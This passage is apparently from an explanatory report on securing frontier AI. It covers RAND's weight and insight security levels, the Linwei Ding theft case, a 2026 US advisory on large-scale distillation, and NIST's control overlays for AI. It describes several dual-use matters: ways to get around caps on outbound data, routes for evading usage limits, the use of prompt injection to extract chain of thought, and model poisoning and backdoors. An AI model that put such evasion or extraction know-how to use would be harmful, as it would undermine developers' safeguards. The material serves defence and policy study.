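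SL2 should stop a competent professional who is looking for an easy target. The weights stay on servers, never laptops, and the company keeps track of every copy. Anyone doing sensitive work logs in with a physical security key, which is much harder to phish than a texted code. Outside testers try to break in, and a qualified team is on call day and night. These are established industry practices, but applying them everywhere is difficult, and one neglected server can defeat the other protections. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

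SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. Instead, they can use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work in a closed room on computers without outside connections. RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the closed room and 20 to copy the weights. Sensitive code changes need approval from at least two people. The company also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives the team employee credentials so that it can act as a dishonest insider.

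Reaching SL3 takes more money and discipline than reaching SL2, but mostly doesn't require new inventions. Often the obstacle is that the security measures are inconvenient. For example, RAND noted that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings require full access to the weights, so researchers would have to adapt or replace them.

SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. The developer no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. The weights are kept on separate machines, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated during processing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for full commercial use on AI chips. The benchmark includes about 100 security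 staff, at least ten of them with direct experience of state-level hacking, and a security team veto over risky product decisions.

A developer could not immediately buy everything SL4 requires. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's storage rules and thought data centres might need a different layout. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside components.

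SL5 should give a plausible defence against most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A model's weights stay on a network completely cut off from the outside, except when the model is serving customers. For models in service, RAND recommended developing a sealed device that could run a model but never release its weights, similar to the devices banks use for encryption keys. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time, expected some of the work to take years, and thought completing it would probably require help from the national security community.

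The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. The extra layers guard against zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. Two layers may stop an intruder who has one zero-day but not an intruder who has 50. A gang may have one or two, while a state may have dozens, and RAND points to a Chinese law that requires people who find flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker.

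RAND advised developers to get one level's safeguards working well before spending heavily on the next. But it said a developer that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest work early.

### The arithmetic of an outbound-data cap

Several of the higher levels limit how fast data can leave the protected machines. Because the weights are large, a thief who gets inside would still need a long time to copy them.

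A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 megabit a second, a slow home connection by current standards, would take about 185 days.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND's researchers point out that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to four bits, a quarter of its size in this example. Many large models are also divided into parts, only some of which handle any given word, so a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. SL4's benchmark suggests a much tighter cap, for example 5% of the weights a year, which for this model is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits a second.

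| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 20 years |
| A four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 15 months |

The cap of 1 megabit a second therefore gives less protection than it appears to. Even 185 days may be too short to detect a theft because, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. RAND recommends calculating the cap as if the weights were no more than a tenth of their actual size. That would cut the annual allowance to 10 gigabytes, and the smallest theft in the table would then take more than 12 years.

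But customers' answers must leave through the same connection. The 100-gigabyte cap allows roughly 500 English words a second across all users, and the stricter version about 50. A popular chatbot sends far more. A developer could spread customers over many protected machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. But a thief who controlled about 40 of them could take a different part of the weights from each, bringing the combined rate back to 1 megabit a second. This trade-off helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to business.

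Caps on individual researchers avoid part of the problem, because staff need far less output than the public does. For SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need over 40 years to remove the four-bit copy. RAND also suggests allowing 50 of these accounts, and an attacker who controlled them all could finish in ten months. The quota therefore protects well against one insider but poorly against an intruder who has taken over the account system, unless a separate limit covers all accounts together.

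Several kinds of attack avoid the cap. A thief can carry out a disk without using the network. Distillation needs only the model's answers, which the developer sends out on purpose. An encryption key or a description of the architecture is small enough to send out in moments. An attacker who wants to alter the model has to send data in rather than out. RAND also concedes that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous, because they would be quicker to copy.

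### How far the levels can be trusted

The estimates behind the scale are expert judgements, with less support than a table of 190 scores suggests. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

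A larger limitation is that the scores estimate what happens when an attacker targets a company at about SL1, not how much the chance of success falls once the company adopts the SL3 or SL4 safeguards. RAND has no trial in which crime syndicates attacked systems at SL3 and failed. The claim that a benchmark will achieve its goal is therefore a separate judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and were most divided about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 safeguards would already stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

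They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a model could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Even when they agreed that a safeguard belonged on the list, they often disagreed about how much it contributed. A developer that has adopted most of a benchmark's safeguards therefore cannot tell from the list whether the missing ones are minor or essential.

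RAND answers these objections by claiming less for the levels than some users do. It describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them over time. Irregular, the company that Lahav now heads, also calls them preliminary. RAND defends fixed levels on the practical ground that companies may reach very different answers if each defines adequate security for itself, and the public bears part of the harm when one is wrong. A shared scale at least lets a government ask a developer which attackers it can stop.

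The levels are useful, but a developer's rating should reflect the easiest route to its weights. A developer with excellent software defences and a forgotten copy of the weights on an ordinary server does not have SL3 or SL4 protection, because a thief can steal that copy instead. Averaging across areas of security would be misleading, since strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. An assessor can find the easiest route only by looking at the whole organisation.

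RAND's study left out open-weight models and tampering, so the levels do not apply to either. It also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. Protecting weights from a government that uses force or its intelligence services against companies on its own soil would be considerably harder than the levels imply.

RAND's scores date from 2024, and it marked seven vectors, including deceiving staff and all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly. The attacker classes also depend on how many skilled people an operation needs, and Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If AI systems can do some of the work of ten professionals, a small group with an OC2 budget may be able to attempt what once took an OC3 team. The goals of the security levels would stay the same, but more attackers would qualify for each class, and reaching SL2 would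 protect a developer from fewer of them.

### Nevo's plan for reaching SL5

A year after the report, Nevo proposed a national effort to make SL5 possible within two to three years. He argued that companies would not do it alone, for two reasons. First, they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, for example, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not.

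Under his plan, the White House would coordinate the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and research funders. The work falls into five areas:

- In software, government researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.
- For hardware, agencies would help companies to use anti-tampering technology that the government has so far kept to itself, and would trace where components come from.
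- Staff with sensitive access would undergo deeper background checks, for which Nevo sees a precedent in nuclear regulation.
- Facilities would begin with small pilot sites and end with full-scale secure data centres, owned by the government and run with private partners.
- In continuing operations, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months to test them, using secret flaws, physical intrusion and deception.

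The plan goes further than the 2024 levels because it covers malicious changes and sabotage as well as theft. The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo says the aim is "optionality", meaning the country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to require them. He argues that this would not in itself slow AI development.

The case for starting early is strong, because nobody can build and test a secure data centre in the weeks after a model turns out to be dangerous. But optional tools would not solve the problem of competition. If companies avoid expensive security because their rivals do, many will also avoid SL5 tools that slow their researchers down, even if the government has paid to develop them. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require companies to use the tools, reward them for doing so or leave the choice to them. Without that decision,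 his plan can make SL5 available but may not make any model more secure.

The pilot sites have a similar limit because they would run finished models but not train new ones. Nevo suggests moving models there in an emergency if they prove sensitive only after training. By then the weights would have spent months on less secure machines, and moving them would not recover a copy that someone had already taken.

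## Stolen know-how and copied outputs

A secure data centre can protect a model's weights, but much of the model's value lies in the know-how of the people who built it and in the answers it gives to customers. A developer can't lock these up like a file, because researchers have to share what they know to do their work and the company earns its money by providing answers.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

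Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories, all covering this hardware and software rather than model weights.

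Ding's job entitled him to read the material he took. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, while prosecutors at trial spoke of more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the figure as more than 2,000 pages.

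Google took reasonable precautions by ordinary standards. It required two-factor authentication at login, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work involved them, and monitored certain data transfers. It also logged uploads to outside storage services and compared where employees used their badges to open doors with where they logged in.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not find the earlier uploads until about 29 December, more than 19 months after the first one. It found them after learning that he had presented himself as chief executive of a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing. Camera footage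 then showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was abroad.

Google's investigators found the old uploads by searching Ding's network history, which they could have done three weeks earlier, when they first caught him. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which puts the download after his interview. By then the files had been in his personal account for months, so an earlier search would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

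A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Only the espionage charge requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to order a new trial and found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he left the theft convictions in place but acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

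On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for Ding's conduct, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

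The acquittal makes little difference to how a developer should defend itself, since Google lost the same documents whether Ding wanted to get rich or to serve a government. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went unnoticed for 19 months, so a trained agent who stayed away from public investor conferences might have gone undetected for much longer. One prosecution can't show how common such thefts are, because only thefts that companies discover can reach a court.

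### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) addresses this problem. Its definition of algorithmic insights covers techniques used in training a model, such as its architecture or a new way to clean data, and methods that improve it afterwards. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. The definition also covers ways to run a finished model faster or get better answers from it. It treats chips as a separate input, so it excludes some of what Ding took, but design documents for chips and algorithms can leak in the same ways.

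Four properties affect how hard an idea is to protect. A short idea is easier to memorise or repeat than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. When many employees need an idea for their work, more people could reveal it. The same idea may exist in several forms, such as code, a design document and the memories of the people who wrote them, and each form needs different protection. Finally, outsiders can sometimes work out an idea by watching what the model does.

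Ding's method of copying text from a file into a note changed the text's form without reducing its value. A system that looks only for the original file could miss the copy, and no such system can stop an engineer from describing the design to someone.

The most valuable ideas may also be short. RAND's experts thought an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A developer's most valuable secrets may therefore not be its best protected.

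Such secrets can be very valuable. RAND cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 showing that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old techniques would need roughly eight times as much computing power to get the same result. A thief who obtained one technique would close only part of that gap, because it reflects many improvements combined.

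A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model almost at once, while one who steals a training method still needs chips, data and capable engineers but can apply the method to every later model. RAND's researchers argue that a rival that had learned RLHF before its inventors published it could have improved each language model it trained from then on. A poorly equipped thief might gain little directly but could sell the method to someone with better resources.

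### Forty-four routes and five levels

RAND identified 44 attack vectors for know-how, compared with 38 for weights. It drew on published research, interviews and a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts. The experts rated threats from people and from weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In its earlier study of weights, RAND judged bribery to be beyond amateurs. Know-how is more exposed because an employee may give it away by accident in a conference talk or casual conversation, and the listener needs no money or hacking skill.

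The ratings are rougher than those for weights. Each expert made a yes-or-no judgement about each vector, and RAND converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, and is not an estimate of how often it would succeed.

RAND then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to one of its five classes of attacker. A developer must first protect the weights to a suitable level, and the insight levels add further measures.

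| Level | Main measures | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Security fundamentals and established industry practice, with the first compartments at ISL2 | Minimal burden |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, separated networks, checks on suppliers | More substantial, but probably achievable in a recognisable company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, a compartmented supply chain, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to reshape daily work, and may require government help |

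From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is to divide the developer's information, staff and computers into compartments, so that each person can reach only what a particular job requires. Fewer machines then hold any given idea, and fewer people understand all of it. This limits what can leak if an employee leaves for a rival or an attacker takes over an employee's account.

RAND's researchers say that the measures at the lower levels closely match industry best practice, which most frontier developers might already follow. They relied on experts and published work rather than inspections of the companies, so they could not confirm this. The claim is plausible for ISL1 and ISL2, but a developer could follow good industry practice and still be poorly protected against its own staff. Google had many conventional safeguards when Ding copied its files, and RAND introduces formal insider-threat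 programmes only at ISL3.

RAND also leaves the hardest choice, which ideas to keep secret, to the developer. It does not rank the measures within a level, and it accepts that a company may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a much lower one for its know-how. This flexibility makes the framework practical for companies with different priorities, but a government that wanted to use it as a standard would first have to decide which ideas deserve protection.

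### The distillation advisory

Copying a model through its answers, known as distillation, requires no insider. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI in the US accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

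According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to help train its V3 and R1 models, and that Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable for Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

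American developers do not offer their services in every country, and they limit how much each customer can use. To get around these rules, the agencies say, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that disguise a request's country of origin, and spread their requests over many premium accounts. If one route closed, their systems automatically switched to another. The agencies matched much of this activity to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Help Net Security notes that the catalogue does not cover some of the techniques, so a developer that checked its defences only against ATLAS could miss them.

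Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already made the accusation in April, in a memo to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called that charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Neither Engadget nor MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* carried a reply from any of the six companies to the September advisory.

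Distillation is also common and often legitimate. A developer may use it to make a small, cheap version of its own large model. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to the scale of the copying, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Whether a customer is distilling a model lawfully can therefore depend on contract terms that cannot be determined from the requests alone, which limits what a technical safeguard can detect.

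### What distillation can and cannot transfer

To distil another company's model, a developer collects many prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. After discarding poor answers, it trains its own model, called the student, to produce similar ones. Each example changes the student's weights slightly, and if the training works, the student also improves on problems it wasn't trained on.

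The method works best for abilities that are visible in the answers, such as writing code, following a legal format or solving a type of problem step by step. The steps from question to answer are especially useful to the student, so copiers try to obtain the teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it replies. Some developers hide this working. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* mentions prompt injection among the methods the companies allegedly used to reveal it.

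Unlike a thief with the weights, a copier who trains a student model on a teacher's outputs gets only an approximation and must keep querying the teacher as it improves. The student does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training code. It learns little about abilities the copier never tested, and it can pick up the teacher's mistakes. A small student may also be unable to imitate everything it sees. But the copier chooses the training examples and can leave out the teacher's refusals, so the student may not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

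The alleged quantities are large for this purpose but small compared with all the data used to train a model. Developers generally begin training large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens could not replace that stage. They could matter much more in later training, where developers use far fewer examples to teach particular skills. The six companies would still have needed their own chips, data and engineers.

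DeepSeek shows how hard it is to separate copying from original work. The company reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, but the agencies object that this leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. RAND's researchers attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. The agencies may be right that distillation saved the Chinese companies time and money, but a count of tokens can't show how much of their progress came from it.

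### Defences that also affect customers

The agencies recommend that developers immediately start looking for unusual accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation, and sharing information with cloud providers and resellers. Sharing information is probably the most important step, because a company that spreads its requests over several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

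Warning signs include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A business that has automated its paperwork can show the same signs. The agencies therefore also recommend stronger identity checks, which would help developers distinguish such businesses from accounts that copy outputs, but would make the service less convenient and less private for all users.

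Help Net Security lists milder responses for suspected cases, such as showing less of the model's reasoning, varying the style of its answers or reaching the correct answer by a different path. A developer can also switch the customer to a weaker model without telling them. These measures make the answers less useful for training, but they could harm an honest customer who relies on the answers without knowing they have changed. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies test answers for signs of these countermeasures, so developers may have to keep changing them.

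None of these defences can stop distillation completely while the public can use the model. Caps on outbound data would not stop it either, since a billion tokens of English text is only about 4 gigabytes.

### What secrecy costs research

RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for know-how than for weights at ISL4 and ISL5. A company can guard weights by controlling a few servers, but to guard know-how it must restrict the conversations, documents and travel of the people who produce it.

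Compartments prevent some useful conversations as well as harmful ones. A team may repeat an experiment that failed for another team, or miss an error that a colleague outside the compartment would have caught. RAND points out that training techniques often require broad access within research teams, because people have to apply and improve them together. Strict vetting also slows hiring and reduces the number of people a company can hire.

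Limits on publishing hold back the wider field. Researchers published both the transformer and RLHF in 2017, and AI developers, including the inventors' own employers, have since benefited from what others built on them. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding faults in a method, leaving only the company's own staff to check it.

Suppose that strict secrecy slowed a developer's research by 10%. After two years, the developer would be about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay is worth accepting if it keeps a rival from gaining a year's worth of techniques, but not if the rival would have discovered them within weeks. The 10% is only an assumption. Nobody has measured the true slowdown, which could be much smaller or larger.

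According to RAND, an idea's "shelf life", the time it stays valuable, can range from weeks to years. This favours keeping a few techniques that rivals are unlikely to find soon in strict compartments and protecting the rest with ISL3 measures. However, researchers may not recognise an important idea until many colleagues have heard about it.

Some useful measures would hardly slow research. On the day Google first questioned Ding, it could have searched his full upload history without restricting any other engineer's work. A company can also tell staff what not to discuss at conferences and remove access that people no longer need. These steps would not stop a leading state's best effort, but a developer has little reason to accept the heavy burden of ISL4 before taking them.

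## NIST's control overlays for AI systems

A developer can use RAND's levels to decide which attackers to prepare for, but an auditor also needs exact requirements to check. Many US organisations take their requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, which the agency has been adapting to AI since 2025.

### How the catalogue works

The current edition, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts the controls into 20 families. Some families, such as Access Control, deal mainly with technology, while others, such as Personnel Security and Supply Chain Risk Management, deal with staff, buildings or suppliers.

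Each control's code combines its family's initials with a number. AC-06, for example, is the Access Control family's rule of least privilege, which gives people and programs only the access their work requires. Many controls also have optional additions called enhancements, numbered in brackets. SC-07 protects the boundary between a system and the outside world, and its enhancement SC-07(10) adds measures to stop anyone from sending data out without permission.

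An entry in the catalogue contains a requirement, a discussion of how to apply it, and a list of related controls. Many requirements have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to repeat a check (NIST, 2020). This lets small and large agencies follow the same rule, but it also means that two organisations can both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

Organisations usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has one baseline for privacy and separate ones for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where impact means the harm a breach could do. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, a breach of a moderate-impact system would have serious effects, and a breach of a high-impact system severe or catastrophic ones. RAND's levels differ in that they depend on who might attack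 the organisation.

### What an overlay changes

Overlay writers can add controls to a baseline, remove or reword them, fill in blanks and give extra guidance. Anyone may write an overlay, according to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). MITRE has selected its own set of SP 800-53 controls for AI. Its *SAFE-AI Full Report* points out that most organisations run language models that someone else trained and have little or no means of judging the risk.

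Pillitteri and Vassilev described a method with four steps:

1. Choose a use case, such as staff using a language model at work.
2. Assess its security risks, considering the threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, and the likelihood and impact of each.
3. Select controls for those risks and tailor them.
4. Compare the selected controls with those the organisation already has, and look for gaps.

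They used model poisoning as an example, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly or contains a hidden backdoor. Their possible controls included least privilege, change approval, supplier checks, and checks that nobody has altered software. None of these is specific to AI, and a well-run company might already have them all. But companies often apply a control to only some of their machines. For example, a company might check the programs on its office computers for tampering but not the model files on its training servers. The fourth step should reveal such gaps.

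### From concept paper to drafts

NIST published its concept paper on the overlays on 14 August 2025. Feedback at an earlier workshop had led NIST to plan guidelines focused on implementation, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The concept paper proposed five use cases, which NIST later assigned to four volumes of a series of interagency reports (IRs).

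| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Models that forecast outcomes or classify cases, for example in credit decisions | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Staff using a language model to summarise documents or analyse data | IR 8605B |
| AI developers | Organisations that build models | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | An AI system that takes actions with limited human supervision | IR 8605D |
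| Multiple agents | Several such systems working together | IR 8605D |

A further volume, IR 8605, will explain the method.

NIST started with predictive AI. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline with two scenarios. In one, a company uses a model to predict from sensor data when its equipment will fail, and updates the model with records of the repairs that proved necessary. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen job applications, and updates it after interviews and hires. Both scenarios cover models on the company's own servers and in the cloud. The recruitment model is more exposed because any applicant can send it a document.

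The outline has worked entries for 11 controls and names 48 more that NIST might include. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has in place, and the other six would be additional requirements. NIST did not change the wording of any of the 11, and it suggested how to fill in a blank for only one. Almost everything new in the outline is therefore guidance on applying existing controls to AI.

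None of the 59 controls comes from the Personnel Security family, and the only two from the physical protection family concern voltage and environmental alarms. The moderate baseline already includes staff screening and control of entry to buildings, so an ordinary company would already have these safeguards. But the overlay would add no protection against the bribed or planted employees that RAND's experts worried about. NIST described the list as incomplete, so this could change.

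The project has fallen well behind its timetable. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to April to June. It planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from 28 April, shows both volumes still being drafted.

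NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026. The updated project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline but no full draft of any volume, 14 months after the concept paper.

### One control applied to a fine-tuned model

NIST suggested a value for one control, RA-05, which covers monitoring and scanning for vulnerabilities. Under its general wording, an organisation must scan its systems and applications at a frequency it chooses, and whenever someone reports a new flaw that might affect them. It must analyse the results, repair genuine flaws by a deadline it sets, and share what it learns with staff who look after similar systems.

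Suppose a manufacturer obtains a model that predicts equipment failures and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on data from its own machines. The manufacturer's existing scanner may cover operating systems and office software but miss much of what the model depends on. NIST advises organisations to consider machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, temporary computing resources, and model files. The manufacturer would have to list these components and find tools that can check them.

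NIST suggests scanning when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. The pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains the model and deploys it. If the manufacturer retrains the model every month and counts each update as significant, it will scan at least 12 times a year. It may scan far less often and still comply if it counts only a switch to a different model as significant.

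The outline does not specify how quickly flaws must be repaired, so each manufacturer can set its own deadline. One could repair a critical flaw within two days and another could take two months to repair the same flaw, and both would meet their deadlines. RAND's lowest security level is stricter because it normally gives a company two weeks to install updates.

NIST links RA-05 to poisoning attacks in its taxonomy, but scanning is only a partial defence against them. A scan could reveal a faulty library through which an attacker might alter the model, but not false repair records that someone had entered in the training data. For those, the manufacturer would need other controls, such as checking inputs and recording where data came from, both of which are among the 48 candidates. A scan can also miss known flaws, as many scanners missed the disputed one in Ray. An auditor who checks only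 whether the manufacturer ran its scans on time would not notice the missed flaws.

### NIST's other documents on AI security

The overlays are for people who install and audit safeguards. Other NIST documents help managers set priorities, developers organise their work, and researchers describe attacks consistently.

| Document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (draft IR 8596) | Helps security managers to set goals and priorities for AI |
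| SP 800-218A | Gives secure development practices for generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models |
| AI 100-2 | Names and classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them |
| AI 800-1 (draft) | Helps developers to reduce the risk that people misuse a model to cause serious harm |
| SP 800-239 (draft) | Analyses threats and gaps in the security of AI data centres |

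The overlays draw directly on AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST matches attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, and tailors the controls to the use case. Vassilev also helped present the overlay project.

The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less specific. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which groups security goals under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. For each goal, the draft covers three areas:

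- securing AI systems
- using AI for defence
- resisting attackers who use AI

It also gives most goals a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each area.

Commenters on the draft wanted clearer definitions of these priorities and an explanation of how NIST had chosen the ratings. In April, NIST offered four options: refine the three levels, add a fourth, replace them with a measure of how far AI changes ordinary security practice, or drop the ratings. Its sample entry covered managing identities and passwords, including separate identities for AI systems. For securing AI systems, the sample rated this 1 on the existing scale but "minimal" on the replacement scale. A rating based on novelty could therefore lead a busy team to neglect a familiar but important safeguard. Separate ratings for urgency and novelty would be better for deciding what to fix first.

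SP 800-239 covers the machines and networks on which models train and run. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* reports that the draft treats security in a shared data centre as the joint responsibility of the operator, its tenants and the models' owners, with more emphasis on the operator. This division of responsibility is relevant to the NVIDIA container flaw, where a customer could do little about a weakness in the operator's machines.

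### The use case for AI developers

The planned volume for developers, IR 8605C, would come closest to describing how to build ordinary AI systems securely from start to finish. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping between the SP 800-53 controls and the advice in both SP 800-218A and the draft of AI 800-1.

SP 800-218A adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI. It identifies the model artifacts (files that go into a model or come out of training) that matter most for security and gives good practices for protecting them. The practices include protecting weights from unauthorised access and changes, and checking training data for signs of poisoning before use. A developer that already follows SP 800-53 would benefit from knowing which of its existing controls meet each practice and which controls it still has to add.

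NIST has not published the mapping, but the controls it lists for predictive AI suggest how one might cover a model's development:

- Before training, the developer records where its data and software came from (SR-04) and checks inputs (SI-10).
- During training, each program gets its own identity and can reach only the data, model files and computers it needs (AC-06). Changes to the system need approval (CM-03).
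- In storage, the developer protects the weights from being read (SC-28) and checks that nobody has altered them (SI-07).
- Before release, it analyses likely threats (SA-11(02)), hires or assigns people to attack the system (SA-11(05)), and holds back a model that fails to meet its quality measures (SA-15(01)).
- In service, it watches for signs that someone is trying to extract information about the model (SI-04(02)) and applies the lessons to its next model (SA-15(08)).

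This would give a developer a sequence of tasks and give an auditor records to inspect at each stage. The separate identities in AC-06 are especially useful because an attacker who takes over a minor monitoring tool gets only what that tool can read. If every program in the training pipeline shared one account, the same attacker could reach the weights.

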